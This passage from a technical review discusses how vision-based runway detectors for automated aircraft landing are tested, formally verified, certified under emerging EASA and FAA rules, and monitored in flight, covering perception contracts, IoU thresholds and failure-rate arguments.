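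Other researchers have looked for substitutes for the camera equations. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) cites one study that verifies image-based controllers with generative models, which are networks that produce images, and another that replaces the vision system with a simpler approximation. A generative model can supply more realistic images than geometry alone, but the proof then covers only images that the model can produce.

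*Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, by Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues, uses realistic images but gives no formal proof. Their system lands a simulated Beechcraft Baron 58, a light twin-engined aircraft, at Ann Arbor airport in the X-Plane flight simulator. A YOLO detector finds the runway's bounding box, and the system masks out the rest of the picture. An image-matching method then locates landmarks inside the box by comparing it with reference pictures, PnP calculates the aircraft's pose from those landmarks, and a conventional controller steers.

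The researchers set five requirements for the last 800 metres of the approach, limiting forward, sideways and vertical speed, sideways position and height. They then used a program called Breach to search for flights that violated these requirements. They first ran the search without the camera, giving the controller true values plus noise, to measure how much error it could tolerate.

| Quantity | Error tolerated in the search | Average error of the vision system |
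|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 6.5 m | 0.28 m |
| Distance to the runway | 15% | 4.4 m |
| Height | 16% | 0.69 m |
| Roll | 2° | 0.07° |
| Yaw | 2.5° | 0.04° |
| Pitch | 6° | 0.06° |

When the approach began on the correct glide path, the vision system's errors stayed within these tolerances and the landing met all five requirements. Shoouri and colleagues then started the aircraft up to 10 metres off the path, on a grid of 441 positions. With true values, the controller could handle sideways offsets from −6 to 7 metres and vertical offsets from −9 to 8 metres. With the camera in the loop, the ranges shrank to −4 to 6 metres sideways and −7 to 6 metres vertically. In some of the failures, the aircraft swung so far that the runway left the camera's view. Box stability cannot rule this out, because it applies only to images that contain a runway.

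The tolerances are estimates from simulation, not proven limits. For each noise level, Breach varied one quantity at a time and tried only five samples, and the simulation had no wind. The requirements also need scrutiny, because the one for sideways position is very loose. It allows two degrees either side of the centre line, measured from a point 3,048 metres beyond the start of the runway. At the start of the runway, this permits an offset of 106 metres, which would miss most runways. The much tighter tolerance of 6.5 metres comes from the limit on sideways speed.

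An engineer might still use tolerances like these to choose the IoU threshold, which Cohen and colleagues left open. Suppose a runway is 45 metres wide and seen straight on, and a simple system estimates the aircraft's position from the box alone, with the aircraft's attitude known from other instruments.

- **Sideways position.** If one edge of the box is the equivalent of 13 metres too far out, the centre is off by 6.5 metres and the IoU is 45/58, or 0.78. A smaller centre error therefore requires t above 0.78.
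- **Distance.** The estimate is inversely proportional to the width of the box. To keep it within 15 per cent, the width has to be between 87 and 118 per cent of the correct value, and an IoU of at least 0.87 guarantees this.

At t = 0.5, the box could be half or twice the correct width, so the distance estimate could be wrong by a factor of two. A system that finds the corners inside the box depends less on the box's exact size, but it needs the composition described above.

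Working backwards from the controller in this way gives a limit on the vision system's error at each position, chosen so that the controller is safe whenever the error stays within it. Researchers call this limit a perception contract. One proof covers the controller and the aircraft's motion, and a separate argument has to show that the network's error stays within the limit. For real camera images, that argument usually relies on tests. *A Framework for Testing and Verification of Vision-Based Automated Landing*, a thesis from the University of Illinois, attributes the difficulty of closed-loop verification to the complexity of deep networks, and develops a testing framework for a landing system whose network estimates the pose directly.

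### Rules still in preparation

Conventional certification of aircraft software relies on tracing code back to written requirements. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) explains that machine learning instead infers a function from data. No line of a runway detector's code corresponds to "find the landing threshold", so regulators and manufacturers need other forms of evidence, and as of December 2026 they are still working out which ones.

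The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems into three levels by the role of the human. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems work with people under their oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention. A detector that only displays the runway to a pilot would be Level 1, one that steers while the pilot supervises would be Level 2, and one that lands the aircraft with nobody able to take over would be Level 3.

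EASA develops guidance in "concept papers" before turning it into rules. Issue 02 covers Levels 1 and 2 and is 283 pages long. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03, which adds Level 3 and further techniques such as reinforcement learning. It accepted comments until 12 August.

The rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA says the proposal responds to the requirements of the EU's AI Act and is meant to maintain the current level of safety. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A second proposal is intended to adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

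The technical detail will come largely from a joint standard by EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, and its American counterpart SAE. The standard is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. The joint committee has existed since 2019. In August 2025, Jahn (2025) told a technical meeting of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that publication was planned for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, with supporting information and worked use cases due in June 2027.

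The FAA has so far been involved mainly through research and cooperation. It published the 2021 report on Daedalean's runway guidance that inspired the two-stage design. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the two agencies said their leaders would regularly review joint work on certification pathways, flight deck automation and data sharing. Neither step sets a requirement for neural networks or an IoU threshold.

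### Where an IoU certificate fits

Cofer's (2023) outline of the joint standard shows where formal proofs could contribute. Developers first define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the network is meant to work, and collect data that represent it. After training, they have to show that the network has no unintended behaviour in terms of generalisation, stability and robustness. They then implement the trained network on the aircraft's computer and verify the implementation by traditional methods. A paper by EASA (2026) for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators adds monitoring in service.

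| Objective | Contribution of an IoU certificate | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stability under small changes | a proof for each tested image | reasons for the size of the perturbations |
| Robustness in difficult conditions | proofs for brightness, contrast and some blur | tests in fog, glare, rain and darkness |
| Generalisation to new runways | none beyond the tested images | tests on independent airports and approaches |
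| Operating domain | proofs at single points inside it | a definition, and evidence of coverage |
| Failure rate | none on its own | statistics, backup systems, a safety assessment |
| Correct implementation | none unless the proof includes rounding | tests on the aircraft's computer |
| Safety in service | none | runtime monitoring |

Stability is the best match, though definitions differ. ISO/IEC, in a draft international standard on the robustness of neural networks, defines it as the ability to produce "invariant output" under specified perturbations. Read literally, this fits the key-point property, which forbids any movement, better than box stability, which lets the box move as long as it still overlaps the true one. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, a talk on networks that replace slower calculations, uses a version with tolerances:

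l_i ≤ f_i(z) ≤ u_i for every output i and every permitted input z.

She places this kind of verification under robustness in ARP6983. For a box detector, the verification would give each edge of the box its own permitted range, so an engineer could set a tight limit for the near end of the runway and a loose one for the far end.

Whatever property is being verified, someone has to justify the perturbation set. *PhD lightning talk* (Cohen, 2023) starts from flight conditions: a given airport in sunny weather, a fixed position, and a roll angle from 0 to 10 degrees. The published runway proofs instead cover white noise of 0.0004, with no argument connecting that number to a camera, an airport or a flight. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds the same gap in EASA's framework, which gives only limited guidance on translating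 operational assumptions into a domain for the neural network.

The choice also affects what a failed proof means. *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* points out that a counterexample outside the operating domain has no significance for certification. Engineers often describe the domain with a separate range for each input, which ignores how the inputs are related. For example, an aircraft on a 3-degree glide path is about 15 metres up at a distance of 280 metres and about 314 metres up at 6 kilometres. Separate ranges would also include an aircraft 15 metres up at 6 kilometres. The paper proposes using the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape containing all the recorded points, and notes that leading verifiers can use it directly.

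This difficulty is extreme for white noise, which includes patterns of pixel changes that no camera would produce. A proof of robustness to white noise still holds for the realistic images it covers. But a counterexample may be an image that could not occur in flight, so an engineer would have to check this before counting it against the detector.

#### Failure rates

Rules for large airliners require catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, which usually means fewer than one per billion flight hours. A fleet would have to fly about three billion hours without such a failure to demonstrate this rate from operation alone with 95 per cent confidence. Manufacturers therefore combine evidence about separate parts. A runway detector would need to meet this rate by itself only if nothing else could catch its errors.

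A worst-case proof can enter such a calculation. If box stability holds throughout a collection of perturbation sets, then

P(unstable box) ≤ P(the image lies outside all the certified sets).

For the published certificates, the right-hand side of the bound is practically 1, because each certificate covers only one rendered image and its perturbations. Certificates over ranges of position, attitude and light would make the bound useful, but applying it would also require data on how often flights stay within those ranges. A PAC guarantee does provide a probability, but it applies to random perturbations of a known image, not to landings.

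### Monitoring in flight

Both groups that verified the two stages expect to need a safeguard during flight. Cohen and colleagues suggest the safety net mentioned earlier, and Kouvaros and colleagues suggest lightweight runtime checks. A monitor cannot measure IoU in flight because there is no ground-truth box, so it has to rely on substitutes.

One is the detector's own confidence, for which Dario and colleagues calculated the cut-off of 0.695 mentioned earlier. Another is consistency over time. Shoouri and colleagues use a Kalman filter, which predicts where each landmark should appear next and replaces any detection too far from the previous one. Comparison with other instruments can also help. When Shoouri and colleagues took the height from the barometer instead of the camera, the average error fell from 0.69 to 0.03 metres.

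Bound propagation could itself serve as a monitor. The intervals for the box's coordinates do not depend on the ground truth, so an aircraft could in principle compute them for small changes to the current image and reject the box if they are too wide. This would detect a prediction that is sensitive to small changes, but not one that consistently mistakes a motorway for the runway. Of the bound propagation methods, IBP would best fit the time available, provided the network was trained for it.

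A monitor is less useful if it fails on the same images as the detector. Suppose the detector gives a misleading box on one landing in 1,000 and the monitor overlooks one such box in 100. If the errors are independent, one landing in 100,000 has an undetected failure. But fog can distort the image and also make the detector overconfident, and the monitor may then overlook most of the misleading boxes. A developer would need evidence about this dependence, which separate tests of the detector and the monitor do not provide.

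False alarms matter too, because each one may force the crew to abandon a good approach. EASA's paper for the Asia-Pacific conference warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks for a workable role with training, alerts, override and recovery. The time available limits that role. The closest runway image that Cohen and colleagues tested shows the view about eight seconds from the start of the runway at 140 knots, a typical approach speed for an airliner. A pilot warned at that point has only those seconds to notice the warning, judge it and take over.
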